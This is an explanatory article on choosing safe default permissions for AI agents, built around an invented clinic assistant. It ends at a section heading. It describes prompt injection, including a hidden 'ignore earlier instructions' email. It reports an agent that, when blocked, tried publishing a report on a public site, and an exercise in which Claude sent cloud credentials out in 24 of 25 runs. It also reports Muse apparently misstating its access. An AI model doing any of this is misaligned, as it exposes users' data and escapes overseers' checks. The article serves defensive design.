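# Safe default settings for AI agents

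## What default settings decide when software can act

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained to produce text) chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. People use agents to write and run code, manage files, fill in forms and send messages. A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen one. A word processor's default might set the typeface of a new document, which the user can change in a few clicks. An agent's defaults determine what it may do to files, accounts and other people before anyone in the organisation has considered what it should be allowed to do. If an office installs an agent and gives it work the same day, it relies on defaults for nearly everything the agent does that day.

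### How an agent acts and where the software can refuse

Take a small clinic, invented as a running example, that installs a purchasing assistant. The assistant reads stock lists and drafts orders for gloves, syringes and the like. The product also contains functions with which it could email suppliers and could place orders on the clinic's account. A nurse types that the gloves are running low and asks the assistant to deal with it. A cycle then begins:

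1. The surrounding software sends the model a block of text, which holds the vendor's instructions, the nurse's request and a list of the available tools with the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model returns text. This may be an answer for the nurse, or it may be a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software carry out an action. Here the call asks for the glove entries in the stock list.
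3. The surrounding software reads the call, determines whether to run it and, if the answer is yes, runs it.
4. It adds the result (four boxes left, say) to the text and sends everything back to the model, which returns its next call, perhaps to write a draft order.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or something stops it. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the same cycle, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

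The model produces only text, and the surrounding software opens files or sends emails in step 3. An action can therefore be stopped at several points, whatever the model has written. The surrounding software can leave a tool off the list and decline to run any call that names it. It can also check each call and run it, hold it for a person to review, or reject it, according to a rule called the approval mode. While an action runs, the operating system can block a write outside a given folder or a connection to an outside address. A supplier's ordering system can reject the order because the clinic's account has no permission to buy. The surrounding software can also end the cycle after a set number of rounds.

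Anthropic divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. It warns that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine a well-trained model. Anyone judging a deployment therefore has to examine the other three parts as well as the model.

They also have to find every agent path, meaning any route in the product by which a model's output can lead to an action without a person carrying it out. The clinic's email function is an obvious one. The folder of draft orders would be a less obvious one if the accounting system imported all its files overnight and sent them to the supplier. The assistant would then be placing orders even though nobody had enabled its ordering function.

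### Defaults, permissions, sandboxes and instructions

A permission records that somebody has allowed an action, such as letting a clinic's assistant read the stock list. A default applies when no such record exists. If the clinic's manager has never considered email, the default determines whether the assistant sends a message to a supplier, waits for approval or doesn't send it.

A sandbox limits an agent's access to files, the network and processes. It enforces these limits outside the model, so they hold whatever the model outputs. A sandbox can be on or off by default. Even when it is on, it achieves little if the vendor has set its limits to allow access to the whole disk and the open internet.

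An instruction in the prompt, such as "never contact a supplier without asking", is weaker than any of these because it is part of the text that the model reads in step 1, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The weakness is clearest under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent has to read. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. In the clinic, the hidden text could be in a supplier's price list. A sandbox without a mail connection would stop the resulting message, but an instruction in the prompt might not, because the model could follow the hidden text instead.

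Software also needs a rule for cases where someone chose a setting but the software can no longer use it. The configuration file may be missing or unreadable, or two files may contradict each other. A system fails closed if it refuses the action in such cases, and fails open if it proceeds as though the restriction had never existed. If the clinic's software fails open, a damaged file could remove all its restrictions, however carefully the clinic chose them.

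### The origin of fail-safe defaults

The preference for refusal is much older than language models. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a flawless system for computers shared by many people, so designers had to rely on principles that reduce the number of flaws and the harm they do. One of their eight principles, which they trace to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows this principle denies access unless someone has stated a condition under which it is allowed.

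Part of their argument is that the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it. A neglected object stays closed if access requires permission, but open if access is allowed unless prohibited.

The other part concerns how mistakes are discovered. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use because people seldom report having too much access. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that starting from refusal makes mistakes easier to notice, but they do not claim that designers who do so make fewer of them.

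Suppose the vendor of the clinic's assistant ships an update with a new function that shares stock levels with suppliers. If the clinic uses last year's list of forbidden functions, the new function will run because it isn't on the list. It would stay off if the clinic used a list of permitted functions instead, and anyone who wanted it would ask for it.

But refusal is not always the safe outcome. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. That door is safe partly because it opens from the inside. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, argues that denying access may no longer be a sufficient rule now that software runs cars and planes. At the clinic, a refused order for gloves is a nuisance in an ordinary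 week and a real problem when the cupboard is empty. Refusal is safe there only if a person learns of it and can order by telephone.

The argument about detection is also somewhat weaker for agents. In 1975 the one refused was usually a person with a reason to complain. When an agent is refused, the refusal goes back to the model as text in step 4, and the model may try another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate check blocked the attempt. Closing one path while leaving another open may therefore achieve less with an agent than with a human user, and could even make things worse. Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, addresses this problem by requiring the system to check every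 access to every object for authority.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protections to be easy enough that people use them routinely and correctly, and they described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A default so strict that everyone switches it off violates the ease-of-use principle, even if it satisfies another.

### What products did by default in April 2026

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Their information on the products came from official documentation, engineering blogs, safety reports and public accounts of incidents, so the survey may miss mechanisms that vendors have not disclosed. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and reconciled their results.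 One of them then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the classifications.

Sixteen of the 21 systems limited what an agent could reach, which was the most common form of human control. Fifteen asked people to approve actions during a run, and 14 let people write policies. Some of those policies were only instructions in the prompt. Wang and colleagues count five production policy layers that rely on the model to comply.

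They also sorted systems by default stance, which they define as what the system does before a user configures it. Most of the products they name are assistants for programmers.

| Default stance | Before anyone configures the system | Examples in the survey by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Default-open | It allows all actions, and the user has to restrict it | Aider, which has no sandbox; Copilot CLI in "YOLO" mode; Cursor with Auto-Run |
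| Default-partial | It allows common actions and asks about dangerous ones | Claude Code in its ask mode; Cursor, which edits files by itself but asks before running shell commands |
| Default-closed | It denies actions until someone configures them | Codex in workspace-write mode; Gemini CLI in restricted mode; Copilot CLI, where the user trusts one directory at a time |
| Tiered | Its stance differs from layer to layer | OpenClaw, which denies at the agent layer and allows tools inside the sandbox; Amazon Bedrock, where someone must attach guardrails on top of inherited access rules |

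The classes are useful, but the sorting is looser than the table suggests. Cursor and Copilot CLI each appear twice. Auto-Run and YOLO mode skip approvals only after a user opts in, so they are open settings rather than open defaults. The survey counts Codex as default-closed, though it also says Codex runs operations inside its sandbox without asking and prompts only when one would cross the boundary. A buyer therefore needs to know which actions "closed by default" covers, since an agent with that label may still have a good deal of freedom within its workspace.

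The table also covers only one month, and defaults change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, described a default under which a person had to approve every file write and shell command. Since 14 August, according to Anthropic, an automated classifier has reviewed these actions by default in new sessions on several plans. Anyone who relies on a default has to check it in the version they are about to install.

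Wang and colleagues claim in their survey that default-open settings were the source of every public incident in its corpus. This is much weaker evidence for strict defaults than it first appears, because they give no count of the incidents and describe only one, the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. They say that Aider has associated incidents too, but give no details. Their explanation of the Replit case also varies. In one passage, the cause is a sandbox configuration so broad that it gave write access to production resources during a development task. In another, the case illustrates scope that widened gradually, and in the appendix it is an instance of a default-open stance. A stricter initial default would have prevented some of these failures more surely than others.

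The survey also has no figures for how many sessions ran under each stance, so its count of incidents cannot give a rate. Suppose that nine in ten sessions ran with open settings and that every session carried the same risk. The probability that five independent incidents all came from open settings would then be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The pattern that Wang and colleagues report would therefore be the most likely outcome even if the default made no difference. Public incident reports also miss the drawbacks of restrictive settings, since an agent that refuses useful work rarely makes the news.

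The reasoning from 1975 still supports the view that open defaults are more dangerous, and so does common sense about an agent with write access to a live database. The incident record adds little support so far, but none of this refutes the view.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Governments have reached a similar position through general security practice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the six, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced the guidance on 1 May.

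The agencies first say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't draw a line between low and high risk. By those criteria, the clinic's draft orders are probably low-risk because a person can discard them, while an order already sent to a supplier is harder to take back.

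The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend default configurations that fail safe by requiring agents "to stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". This goes further than the 1975 principle because it also requires that a person be told about the problem. It is weaker in that someone or something must first recognise that a scenario is uncertain. If the model makes that call, the safeguard depends on the model's judgement in the very situations where it is most likely to be wrong.

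Other recommendations in the same document partly close this gap. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, and agents should be unable to change their own privileges. Tools should come from an approved list, with their versions regularly verified. The system should check authorisation at every request, since an "allow" decision cached at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker exploits it. The agencies list system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation) among the actions that warrant a human checkpoint. An email from the clinic to a supplier would count as network egress.

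The agencies also want graceful degradation, which means that a system keeps working in part when one component fails. This is compatible with stopping if the system blocks only the actions that depend on the failed part. If the clinic's email settings become unreadable, the assistant can keep drafting orders but hold every outgoing message. The agencies advise deploying an agent in phases and giving it more access and autonomy as operators learn how it behaves.

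The document reports no tests of these measures, and its scenarios are illustrations. In one, which is close to the clinic's situation, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor communications. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

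### Four defaults for the clinic's assistant

Four defaults would take away most of what that attacker relied on, or keep the damage small:

- Agent functions stay off until someone with the authority to do so enables them.
- The agent exchanges nothing with any service, agent or person outside the local workspace until someone has explicitly configured that connection.
- The agent's work runs as a bounded local process, inside a sandbox and with a limit that is certain to stop it from repeating forever.
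- A simulated action, meaning one whose effect the software imitates or withholds so that nothing outside the test changes, always carries a label that marks it as simulated.

In the clinic, the manager enables two functions on the first day: reading the stock lists and drafting orders. Email and ordering stay off. The configuration lists no suppliers, so the assistant has no one to email even if a colleague later enables email by mistake. Drafts go into one folder on the clinic's own computer, and no other system imports files from it. The assistant stops after a fixed number of tool calls, even if the stock list is garbled and the model keeps trying to reread it. When the manager wants to see how ordering would work, the assistant prepares an order marked "simulated" on the screen and in the saved record, so that the nurse does not think the gloves have been ordered.

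While the ordering function is off, staff still have to send every order themselves, and a clinic that bought the assistant to avoid that chore will soon want to turn the function on. Each exception the clinic then makes can also contribute to permission drift, the gradual widening of what an agent may do.

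## Deciding which functions start switched off and who can switch them on

The clinic's manager enabled two functions and left two off. Those choices fully determine what the assistant may do only if the product has no other functions and no other route to the same actions. Many products have both, so whoever deploys an agent should list its agent paths before choosing settings.

### Listing the agent paths

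The list of tools the software sends to the model is the natural place to start, but it covers only the actions the model can request by name. Scheduled jobs may start the agent when nobody is present. Plugins add tools or run their own code. One agent may start another in the background with different permissions, and other programs may act on files the agent writes, as the accounting system would if it imported the clinic's drafts. A fallback route in the error-handling code is the easiest to miss, because the product uses it only when the usual route fails and a demonstration is unlikely to show it.

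The list of functions can be long. In late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, described background sessions, scheduled tasks in the cloud, "subagents" that the main agent starts for part of a job, messages between sessions, browser actions, and "mods", which are add-ons that can themselves approve some actions.

The same action can also be checked differently on different paths. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, an interactive session prompts the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside its working folders, while a background session lets Claude read the file without a prompt. The Monitor tool runs commands through the same shell as the main command tool, but before version 2.1.236, a user's rule allowing the whole Monitor tool let its commands run in auto mode without review. Anthropic now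 suspends such rules in auto mode, as it does blanket rules for the main command tool. Anyone who had listed "shell commands" as a single path in an inventory would have missed this problem.

Each path then needs three judgements: whether anyone can undo the action, how far a single call can reach, and who bears the harm if it goes wrong. The clinic's list might look like this:

| Agent path | Can the clinic undo it? | Reach | Who bears the harm | First-day setting |
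|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock lists | Nothing to undo | One folder | Nobody, unless the contents leave the clinic | On |
| Write draft orders | Yes, by deleting the draft | One folder | The clinic, slightly | On |
| Overnight import of drafts into accounting | Only until the supplier ships | Every supplier | The clinic and suppliers | Off |
| Place orders | Only until the supplier ships | The clinic's account | The clinic and suppliers | Off |
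| Email suppliers | No | Anyone with an address | The clinic, suppliers and possibly patients | Off |
| Web form used when email fails | No | Suppliers | The same people as for email | Off |
| Scheduled stock check at 6 a.m. | Depends on what it starts | Every enabled function, with nobody watching | Depends on what it starts | Off |
| Supplier's catalogue plugin | Depends on its code | Whatever its code can open | The clinic and possibly patients | Off |
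| Background agent that compares prices | No, once it has sent a query | Outside websites | The clinic and suppliers | Off |

The scheduled check can do whatever the enabled functions can do, so its rating should match that of the most harmful function it can call. The rating should be reassessed whenever the manager enables another function.

A function that is safe on its own can also become risky when another is switched on. Suppose some lines in the stock list name the patient for whom the clinic reserved an item. Reading that list is harmless while the assistant has no way to send anything out, but once email is on, the assistant could send those names to someone who shouldn't see them. Before enabling a function, the manager should therefore recheck the functions that are already on.

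### When off is the better starting setting

A default affects only the installations that keep it. A clinic that wants ordering on will have it on whichever default the vendor chooses, at most after a minute in the settings. The vendor should therefore ship a function switched off if, among installations that never change the setting, the expected harm of having it on exceeds the benefit.

Off is the better default for a function when *p* × *L* is greater than *s* × *b*. Here *p* is the yearly chance that the function causes a serious loss in an installation where it is on, *L* is the size of that loss, *s* is the share of these installations that would use the function, and *b* is the yearly benefit to each one that does.

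In an invented example, leaving a function on gives each installation a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a 50,000 dollar loss, which is an expected harm of 25 dollars a year. Each installation that would use the function gains 100 dollars a year from it. If 10 per cent of installations would use it, the average benefit lost by switching it off is 10 dollars, so it should start switched off. If 40 per cent would use it, the lost benefit is 40 dollars, so it should start switched on. The break-even point is 25 per cent.

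The chance of a serious loss is the least certain of these inputs, and a vendor may have no good estimate of it. The vendor can instead calculate the threshold the chance must exceed for off to be the right default. That threshold is a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 at 10 per cent use and 1 in 1,250 at 40 per cent use. If the vendor cannot tell whether the true chance is above or below the threshold, the calculation alone does not justify either setting.

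The ease of switching also matters. If 40 of 100 clinics would benefit from the function, and 30 of those 40 find the switch and turn it on, then 70 clinics keep the default and only ten of them lose by it. That is 14 per cent, or about 14 dollars of lost benefit per installation against 25 dollars of expected harm, so the function should start off after all. A switch that people can find and understand greatly reduces the benefit lost under a strict default. If the vendor hides it in a configuration file, more of the 40 clinics go without the function, and the case for starting it on becomes stronger.

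The calculation also assumes that a function can do harm where nobody wants to use it. In most software, a feature that nobody opens seldom hurts anyone, but an agent's model can call any function available to it, and text hidden in a supplier's price list may cause it to do so. If only the clinics that used the function ran the risk, the share *s* would appear on both sides and cancel out, leaving 25 dollars of harm against 100 dollars of benefit, and "on" would be the better default at any level of use. The case for starting with functions off therefore depends heavily on how often models call functions that nobody asked for.

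Adding up gains and losses does not settle cases where the harm falls on third parties, because it treats one person's gain and another's loss as though the same person had both. If the assistant emails a patient's details to a supplier, that patient, who had no say in the setting, does not benefit from the hours other clinics saved on their orders. A vendor could give the patient's loss extra weight, but choosing the weight requires a moral judgement that the calculation cannot provide. The law may also forbid the disclosure, whatever the total.

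Irreversible harm needs separate consideration. If the assistant makes a mess of the draft folder, the clinic can notice, delete the drafts, turn the function off and learn from the mistake with little harm done, but it cannot recall a patient's record from a stranger's inbox. Starting with the function off preserves the option of turning it on later, and an average over thousands of installations leaves out the value of that option. Delay can also do permanent harm if an urgent order goes unsent, but a person with a telephone can usually prevent that. Where harm would be irreversible or would fall on outsiders, the function should start switched off even if the average slightly favours having it on, and someone answerable for that harm should decide whether to enable it.

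### Four ways to switch a function off

A settings page may show "Email: off" while the software underneath does any of several things, and each leaves something possible.

The most thorough option is to leave a function's code out of the installation. A mistake in the settings then can't turn on the clinic's email function, because the code isn't on the computer. But an update could bring the code back, and an agent with a general tool, such as a command shell, might write its own code to send a message.

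The software can instead leave the tool out of the list it sends to the model. This takes little work, and a model that isn't shown an email tool is less likely to try to use one. But the code is still on the machine. The model may guess the name "send_email" or find it in a log, and a carelessly written program will run any function name it recognises. Leaving the tool off the list also doesn't stop a scheduled job that calls the email code directly.

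A flag that the software checks just before execution applies to the model, scheduled jobs and plugins, but only when their requests go through that check. Anyone who can edit the settings file, possibly including the agent, can change the flag. Rules that look for particular wording in a command are even weaker. Anthropic warns that when its Code Mode is on, Claude can run shell commands in forms that a user's blocking rules do not match.

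Finally, the clinic can withhold the credential (the password or key) that the assistant would need to log in to the mail server. The server then rejects the message even if every check in the assistant's own software is faulty. This doesn't prevent actions that need no login, such as deleting local files or filling in a public web form. The assistant may also find someone else's credential on the machine, for instance in a browser where the nurse is signed in. Since version 2.1.257, the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode has by default blocked attempts to read credentials that belong to the computer and not to the task.

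For email and ordering, the clinic should both withhold the credential and check a flag at execution, so that a mistake in one safeguard doesn't disable the other. Removing the tools from the model's list also helps, but it is a poor substitute for these safeguards. Deleting files needs no credential, so the clinic has to prevent it by leaving out the code or using a sandbox.

Switching a function off must also stop it in tasks that are already running. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, sessions already in auto mode on some cloud platforms stayed in it until they ended, even if an administrator disabled it. Sessions now leave auto mode when they receive the new setting. Tests of an off switch should therefore include using it in the middle of a task.

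### Settings that are missing, malformed or named backwards

A flag checked at execution offers no protection if the program misreads it. In Python and JavaScript, for example, any text that isn't empty counts as true in a yes-or-no test. If the clinic's file sets the flag to "false" in quotation marks, a careless check will turn the function on.

Other mistakes come from the name of the setting. If a program treats missing values as false, deleting the line that sets `require_approval` to true removes the protection. A setting called `allow_without_approval` avoids this because both "false" and a missing value leave the protection in place. Claude Code has settings of both kinds. `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` gives protection only if someone sets it to true. The setting `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` must be true to remove a warning, so an empty file leaves the warning in place.

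Fallbacks need the same scrutiny, and Anthropic's documentation describes some that keep a check in place and one that can bypass it. In auto mode, Claude Code can ask Anthropic's server to review an action. If the server doesn't review that session at all, Claude Code asks a reviewing model itself. If the server should have reviewed an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. In one permissive mode, users can turn off the prompt that appears before especially destructive deletions, but it still appears while Claude Code cannot read the administrator's settings. By default, however, a sandboxed command can be retried outside the sandbox, and an earlier allow rule can approve the retry without asking anyone. Strict sandbox mode prevents these retries.

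A check that fails closed can be short:

```
function run(name, inputs):
    try:
        allowed = may_run(name)
    on any error:
        allowed = false

    if allowed is not exactly true:
        record_refusal(name)
        notify_person(name)
        return "The settings refused this action. It is not a fault."

    return execute(name, inputs)

function may_run(name):
    if name is not in KNOWN_FUNCTIONS:                     return false
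    if setting("administrator", name) is not ON:           return false
    if setting("user", name) is not ON:                    return false
    if setting("project", name) is not ON or NOT_SET:      return false
    return true
```

`setting` returns ON only for a true value of the right type, OFF for a false one, and NOT_SET when a readable file has no entry for that function. It returns ERROR for anything else, including the word "false" in quotation marks, an unreadable file, or two entries that disagree. The action proceeds only if both the administrator's and the user's settings are ON. The project's file can block an action but can't permit one that the administrator or user has refused. A scheduled job or plugin that calls `execute` directly would bypass these checks, so the programmer has to make `run` the only way to reach it.

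A refusal needs careful wording, because an agent may mistake an unclear one for a different error. According to Apple's release notes for macOS 27, quoted in the Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), the system no longer asks the user when an app tries to open files in the protected storage of another developer's app. It denies access by default, and the user can change this in the privacy settings. Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes a side effect. The system still gives the app a normal-looking path to the storage, so the denial appears only when the app tries to read a file, and it looks as though the file is missing. This could waste a programmer's time, and an agent might conclude that the file was gone and create a new one, or search the disk for a copy. The pseudocode therefore labels the refusal as a refusal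 and also notifies a person.

### Which settings file wins

When two files set the same option differently, most configuration systems use the value from the higher-ranked file. According to Anthropic, an administrator's settings rank highest in Claude Code, followed by options typed at launch, a user's private settings for one project, that project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. This order suits ordinary preferences. For example, a team may want everyone on its project to format code the same way, whatever each person prefers elsewhere.

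Shared settings create a problem for permissions because they travel with the project folder. Someone who downloads a project also downloads a settings file written by a stranger, and that file overrides their own general settings. If the file could give the agent more freedom, the stranger would decide how much the agent may do on the user's machine, possibly in a project that also contains hidden instructions for the agent. A downloaded project should therefore be able to restrict the agent further but never give it more freedom.

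Claude Code follows this principle in part. In Anthropic's example, the user's settings allow a permission, the project's settings deny it, and the denial prevails. The administrator's settings rank highest, but Anthropic's *Managed settings* notes a few security-sensitive exceptions in which a stricter value from a lower level still applies. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, an organisation can use the operating system to stop employees from editing the administrator's file on machines that the organisation manages.

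Claude Code handles approval modes at the start of a session less consistently. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The table below, drawn from Anthropic's documentation, shows what happens in a new terminal session when a project's settings file requests a different mode and nothing higher in the order overrides it.

| Mode in the project's file | What it would permit | What Claude Code does |
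|---|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything, without checks | Ignores the request and starts in Manual mode |
| `auto` | Actions that a second model has reviewed | Ignores the request and uses the built-in default, even if the user's general settings specify another mode |
| `acceptEdits` | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | Applies it |
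| `plan` | Research and a proposal, with no edits until the user approves | Applies it |
| `dontAsk` | Only actions that need no approval or that a rule already allows | Applies it |

The `acceptEdits` row departs from the principle. A user whose general settings specify Manual mode can open a downloaded project and find that Claude Code edits and deletes files in that folder without asking. The damage stays within the working folder, which may contain only the downloaded files or also the user's work from the past month.

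Since version 2.1.283, the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions has been auto mode, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. If a user has chosen Manual mode in their general settings but opens a project whose file requests auto mode, Claude Code ignores both settings. Together, these two rules imply that the session starts in auto mode, as the project's file requested. Anyone who relies on Manual mode can test this by putting the request in a project file in an empty folder and checking the status bar. Starting with `--permission-mode manual` avoids the problem because an option typed at launch overrides both files. An administrator can also disable auto mode altogether.

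The rules also depend on where a session starts. Conversations started in Anthropic's extension for the VS Code editor do not take their starting mode from the project's settings file. Cloud sessions ignore a request for `bypassPermissions` or `dontAsk`, so a project's settings cannot start a cloud session without checks.

An agent that can edit its own settings could get around any order of precedence. Claude Code treats its settings folder and the files that run when a shell starts as protected paths, and a user's allow rules cannot approve changes to them in advance. In auto mode, the second model approves or blocks each change, and in `bypassPermissions` mode changes go ahead immediately. This falls short of the Five Eyes agencies' recommendation that agents be unable to change their own privileges, since the second model could approve a change by mistake. The `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`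 setting makes the file-editing tools refuse changes to settings files in every mode.

In the clinic, the manager acts as administrator and the nurse as user. A folder of order templates from a supplier's website corresponds to a downloaded project. The manager decides which functions anyone may turn on, and the nurse can turn those on or off for their own work. The templates can rule out a function, for example by marking an order form for submission only by a person. The inventory helps determine who should be able to turn on each function. A nurse can reasonably decide about drafts, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Email could expose patients' information, so that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the clinic's patient records.

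### Full Disk Access and the Muse dispute

Someone authorized to turn on a function can do so without understanding what it does, even if they agree to a prompt first. Apple and Meta ran into this problem in the autumn of 2026.

Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that users should have "full transparency, consent and control" over what apps do with their data. The Full Disk Access permission lets a Mac app read nearly everything on the machine. It exists for programs such as backup services, which have to copy all the files. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that agent apps, including OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse, often encourage users to grant it.

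An app can easily request Full Disk Access on macOS. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that macOS denies an app's first attempt to read a protected file and records the attempt. The app may then appear in the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, and the developer can direct the user to that screen. Access is therefore off by default, but turning on that one switch can expose years of mail and messages to an agent that needed to read only one conversation.

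The dispute began in September, when Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc., tried Muse on a Mac mini and an iPhone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he was discussing the new iPhone with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages when Muse suggested the topic for an article. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications but had no access to his message history. Aten then found that Muse was copying his Messages database and had a target row number of 187,462. He said he had never granted Full Disk Access.

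Meta rejected this account. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that Muse can read messages only if the user enables both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector in Muse, and that the user can revoke access at any time.

An experiment described in *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) supports Meta on the technical point. Reece, a developer, added test code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's app sandbox, and tried to open the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt. When he tried to reach the database by controlling another app that had Full Disk Access, macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse does not read messages without permission, though he says it is hard to establish afterwards what went wrong. His test rules out two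 obvious routes on one machine, but it cannot show whether Aten had turned on the access earlier without realising what it covered, or whether Muse used a route Reece did not try.

If Meta is right, two switches were on while the computer's owner believed that at least one was off. If Aten is right, the system's protection failed. A dated record of who turned on each permission would have done much to settle the matter. Muse's own explanation was no substitute, and Reece thinks the model made it up. Software can also misread the state of a switch. *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a developer's post on Apple's developer site, reports that a common test now shows the permission as off even when the user has granted it. An app that relied on this test might keep asking for access it already had.

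In a notice published on 2 October and quoted by Reuters, Apple said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could put users at risk, and promised that users would be able to grant it "only" through "very explicit user action". Apple also warned, in a sentence quoted by Engadget, that such access to communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with. A better consent screen cannot obtain those people's consent, because they never see it.

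The new controls arrived in November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a screen warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the chosen app. The screen then lists what the app will be able to do, including read, change, delete and export all the user's data and view hidden photos.

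Apple also split up a permission that had covered too much. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* explains that a single setting in macOS 27.2 let an app read and send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. Version 27.3 separates assistive technology from automation and lets users choose which apps an automation tool may control. For example, they could let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, or require it to ask each time.

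Narrower permissions probably matter more than sterner warnings, because a person who clicks through without reading exposes less data if the permission covers one folder instead of the whole disk. Pixel Envy's *Permissions Pollution* criticised an earlier Apple prompt, a weekly reminder about screen recording, because it did not identify the app's developer or show whether the app had changed hands. Its author expected people either to panic or to start accepting the prompt passively. Users can learn more from Apple's new screen about what an app could do, but still not what the developer will do with the data.

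Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 will ask for consent* (2025) reports that agent features in test versions of Windows 11 are off until someone enables them, and that enabling them does not give any agent access to personal files. Each agent has to request that access, and the user can allow it always, allow it once per request or refuse it. But the permission covers six folders together, including Documents, Pictures and Downloads, so a user who wants to share one has to share them all.

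Apple's changes had not reached the general public by 1 December, when TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 “per lo sviluppo” di iOS 27.3* (2026) reported that a third test version had gone only to developers and that the finished release was expected by the middle of the month. It is too early to know whether the new screens change what people decide. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that some early testers have already complained about a menu-bar indicator that appears whenever one app controls another and that they cannot dismiss.

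The changes apply only to new requests, so permissions that users have already granted remain valid. If the clinic's office computer were a Mac and someone had once given an agent Full Disk Access, the agent would keep that access after the update until the manager found the setting and turned it off.

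## Keeping the agent's work inside a local boundary

Full Disk Access is dangerous mainly because of what people keep on their computers. The clinic's office machine probably holds saved passwords, old spreadsheets of patients, and a browser signed in to the bank and the suppliers. An assistant running locally on that machine can reach all of this unless something blocks it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise in February 2026 that exploited this. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading the file that holds the machine's Amazon cloud credentials and sending its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the instruction, a check for departures from the user's wishes could not catch the attack.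 The result shows that the machine itself offered little protection, but all 25 runs used the same prompt, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

### What "local" has to mean

"Local" is a protection only if it describes limits on what the agent's processes can do. There are four:

- The agent can open only named folders, and can write only to those where its task requires it.
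- Its commands have no network connection until someone configures one.
- It holds no production credentials, meaning passwords, keys or signed-in sessions that work on a live system.
- Every process that the agent starts has the same limits.

Each limit covers a gap in the others. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits have to work together. Without network limits, an agent influenced by an attacker could send out any sensitive file it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Limiting credentials matters when a connection has to stay open, since an agent without a password can do less through it.

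The fourth limit, on programs started by the agent's commands, is easy to overlook. If the clinic's assistant runs a script to tidy the stock list, that script may start a second program, which may start a third. The agent's own software might check only the first command, but an operating system can apply the restrictions to the whole chain.

Data can leave the building despite these restrictions. The model usually runs on its vendor's servers, so the surrounding software has to send it whatever the agent reads. If the stock list included a patient's name, that name would leave the clinic as soon as the assistant read it, even if every command ran without network access.

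### How Codex sets its boundary

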